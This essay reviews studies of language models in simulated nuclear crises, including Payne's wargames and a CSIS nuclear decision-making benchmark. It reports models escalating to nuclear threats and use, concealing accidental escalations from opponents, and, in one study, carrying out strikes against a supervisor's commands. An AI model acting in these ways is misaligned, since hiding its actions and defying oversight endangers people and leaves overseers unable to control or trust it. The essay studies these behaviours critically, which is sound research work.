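In the hypothetical clash over the strait, the best late chance to prevent a war was an officer who could refuse to attack a ship. Researchers have begun to test how language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, make decisions like his. They ask a model to lead an imaginary country through a crisis, or to advise a real one, and record how far it escalates.

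These experiments test whether an AI decision-maker chooses to back down, a choice that in July 1914 belonged to monarchs and ministers. Because the researcher can end any game by closing the program, the results do not show whether people can switch off a running system. A model's willingness to back down still has some practical importance, because a leader in a crisis may one day choose from options that a model has drafted.

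### The wargames of 2024

Much of the later work builds on a wargame that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. In each game, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, and each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. Peaceful moves were still more common than escalatory ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the violent and nuclear moves as rare outliers.

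GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. This suggests that such training makes models less likely to escalate, but one model without it is very little evidence.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same simulated US–China crisis, which had no nuclear options. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed.

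A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues bears more directly on whether a model can be stopped. Fujimoto and Benz report that it tested 12 newer models and found simulated nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands. The supervisor tried to stop the model only by instructing it, and a model can fail to follow instructions. Cutting its connection to the weapons does not depend on its cooperation.

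### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed of these simulations, in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

The two countries loosely resembled the superpowers around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear weapons, and State Beta had the larger army. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a score, from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions.

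The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices. A side that got five points ahead won outright. Otherwise, the side with more territory when time ran out won.

Payne also built accidents into the games. When a model chose any nuclear option, even a threat, the computer had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider revealing them, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

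The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. A game against itself counts twice, so each model has 14. (Words such as "chose" and "threatened" describe what a model produced in the game, and do not imply that it wanted anything.)

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
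| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The column for tactical use probably overstates how often the models used a weapon. Two of the rungs above tactical use are only threats to destroy cities, so the column would also count a model that made such a threat without using a weapon.

The same problem affects the study's most widely reported number, 95 per cent. In the results section, Payne gives it as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. He later gives 95 per cent as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. Both figures could be right, since each would mean 20 games out of 21, but the second count includes threats. Neither figure is the share of games in which a model launched a nuclear weapon,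 and all-out nuclear war happened only three times.

The models sometimes reduced the violence, but in about 650 decisions they never chose any of the eight concessions among their 30 options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear actions, which included threats. For actions at the level of tactical nuclear use or higher, Payne reports a de-escalation rate of 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent in an appendix, where the figure is based on only 28 turns.

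### GPT-5.2 and the deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 escalated much further under deadlines. Its median peak in open-ended games was 175 on the ladder, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With deadlines it was 900, between a threat to destroy the enemy's cities and a final warning. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game, but it won all six of its open-ended games against other models and lost four out of six with deadlines.

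GPT-5.2's median of 900 includes two all-out wars that it may not have chosen. In the main text, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other, and that accidents pushed both to 1,000. But in four footnotes he writes that the model chose all-out war. The main text's explanation is possible under the rules, because an accident can move a choice by up to three rungs and 725 is three rungs below the top. Payne has put the full results online, so others can check.

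If the text is right, and we count what GPT-5.2 chose in those two games instead of what happened, its median peak under deadlines falls to about 790, which is still a very large rise from 175.

Stopping one rung short of all-out war was also risky, because any accident during a final warning would start the war. With a 10 per cent risk of an accident each turn, a model that stayed at that rung for five turns would have a 41 per cent chance of starting the war.

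The deadlines may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines threatened the country or its government with destruction, and a third was a winner-take-all race for minerals. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds without an enforced deadline, even when told that its survival required striking first. That is the right kind of comparison, but his list of open-ended games does not include the first-strike scenario. A better test would play each scenario many times, with and without a deadline.

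The deadline also meant that a nuclear strike on the last turn could win territory without retaliation, because the game then ended. Two games ended with knockout nuclear strikes at the deadline. Leaders in 1914 also believed that a few days could be decisive, but they knew that a war would follow. If GPT-5.2 had had to play another ten turns after its attack, it might have chosen differently.

### How far the rules encouraged escalation

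Some of the prompts came close to telling the models to use nuclear weapons. Gemini launched the only deliberate all-out war, on turn four of the first-strike scenario, and in doing so followed the logic of its prompt, which stated that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action before the enemy was ready. Another prompt stated that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason", but that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. The models were also assigned characters to play, and State Beta's leader was dramatic, unpredictable and willing to take risks.

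Payne considers the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that the three models behaved very differently when given the same material, so the setting cannot have determined what they did. This is a good answer to why Claude differed from GPT-5.2, but a weaker one to why all three escalated so far, because the same prompts could have made all of them escalate further.

Another problem is the scoring, under which a model that conceded would lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The ladder included an option to propose a ceasefire, but both sides could not gain from accepting one, because one side's gain was always the other's loss. Real nuclear crises are much closer to an assurance game, since both countries badly want to avoid a nuclear war, and the simulation left out this main reason to compromise.

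But the rules did not force either side to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the other open-ended games it held back even though this made it lose, so it was not acting only to maximise its score. It never made even a symbolic concession, which is rather surprising given this restraint. Payne suggests that training might teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. If models do see concessions this way, the prompts may be part of the reason, since several warned that backing down would lead allies to defect or encourage new challenges.

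### The same model as an adviser

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI published a benchmark that tested GPT-5.2 and seven other models without an opponent or a score. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence or two of pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

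In the escalation scenarios, the model had to choose one of three recommendations: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The last column of the table shows the share of prompts that a model answered the same way all five times.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
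| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

As an adviser, GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use less than once in 10,000 answers. In Payne's games with deadlines, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher every time. A game gives a model more chances to use a weapon, but at one in 10,000 per turn, the chance of at least one use in 15 turns would be only 0.15 per cent. Most of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as the opponent, the scoring, the deadline, or how desperate the position becomes late in a game.

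The researchers also used the benchmark for a cleaner test of pressure, adding sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. These said that the situation threatened the country's survival and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. With them, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 17.0 per cent of the time, up from 12.8. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 percentage points and GLM's by 4.1, and the other five models' rates did not change significantly. This suggests that alarming language alone did not cause the much larger change in GPT-5.2's play, though none of the added sentences set a deadline.

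The choice of country made more difference. Averaged over all eight models, 31 per cent of recommendations were nuclear when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use.

The inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

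A model's restraint in the escalation scenarios also did not predict whether it would support cooperation on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in those scenarios but recommended against cooperating with arms control 54 per cent of the time. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model but rejected arms control 69 per cent of the time.

The benchmark has no human baseline, so we don't know whether experts would have recommended fewer nuclear threats. The fixed options also left out some sensible answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

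### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, consider the alarm about these results premature. They ran a simplified form of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to test whether an ordinary user could make the model less aggressive. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
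|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to plan how to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding about 50 words of advice from research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Every version still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. When the models were asked to think about de-escalation, nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation per game to zero, or from about six to none across eight nations and ten games.

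Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A low temperature makes the model's most likely outputs even more likely. Suppose, to simplify, that a model is choosing between two actions, a protest with 90 per cent probability and an attack with 10 per cent. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to total 100 per cent. The chance of an attack falls to about 1 per cent. But in a crisis where the chance of an attack started at 60 per cent, the same change would raise it to 69 per cent. Lowering the temperature therefore makes an attack less likely only when the model's most likely choice is a mild one, as it apparently was in this wargame.

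Asking for de-escalation worked best, which is encouraging but not very surprising. The model follows hints from its user, so a user who wanted tougher options could presumably get those too. Elbaum and Panter would accept this, since they want models to match their users' aims and do not think all escalation is bad. But the safeguard then depends on the person writing the prompt, who may be frightened or under orders to find military options. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives, so we do not know what those nations gave up by showing restraint.

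Reflection alone may not be enough to prevent escalation. Payne required models to assess the situation and their own judgement before every move, and to explain why they accepted the risk if they planned to match or exceed the move they expected from their opponent. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Elbaum and Panter added a specific request to look for ways to de-escalate. The two studies used different models and games, so their results can both be true, but it would be easy to add Elbaum and Panter's request to Payne's prompts and see whether any model conceded.

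### From simulation to real use

The rates from these experiments are not a reliable guide to how often AI would start a war. An AI advising a real government would probably not have orders to play a reckless premier, and nobody would reward it with territory for escalating further. All of these studies also leave out the person who would stand between the model and the weapons. That person might reject a nuclear threat the model proposed, or might make one they would not have thought of without the model.

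Newer versions have also replaced the models Payne tested, as he expected they soon would. The newer versions might be more cautious, or better at winning. The benchmark did not compare successive versions of the same model, so we can't tell from it which is true.

A model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. GPT-5.2 looked almost passive in open-ended games, but under deadlines it rarely stopped short of extreme threats or nuclear attacks. Even if the deadlines were not the cause, something in the scenarios was, and a buyer who wanted a model for nuclear crises and had tested it only in the open-ended games would have been badly misled.

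The failure to reveal accidents could matter too, particularly if models draft messages between governments. But a government should be able to fix this fairly easily by instructing its model to report any unintended action immediately and testing whether it does. Making the other side believe the report would be harder.

A defence ministry could learn more from testing its own system than from any of these studies. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing a system with the instructions, documents and tools it will have in use, because these can change its behaviour. The ministry could give the system the same simulated crisis a hundred times, half of them with a deadline, and include an offer from the other side for both to halt. It would then know how often the system recommended accepting the offer, and whether the deadline made a difference.
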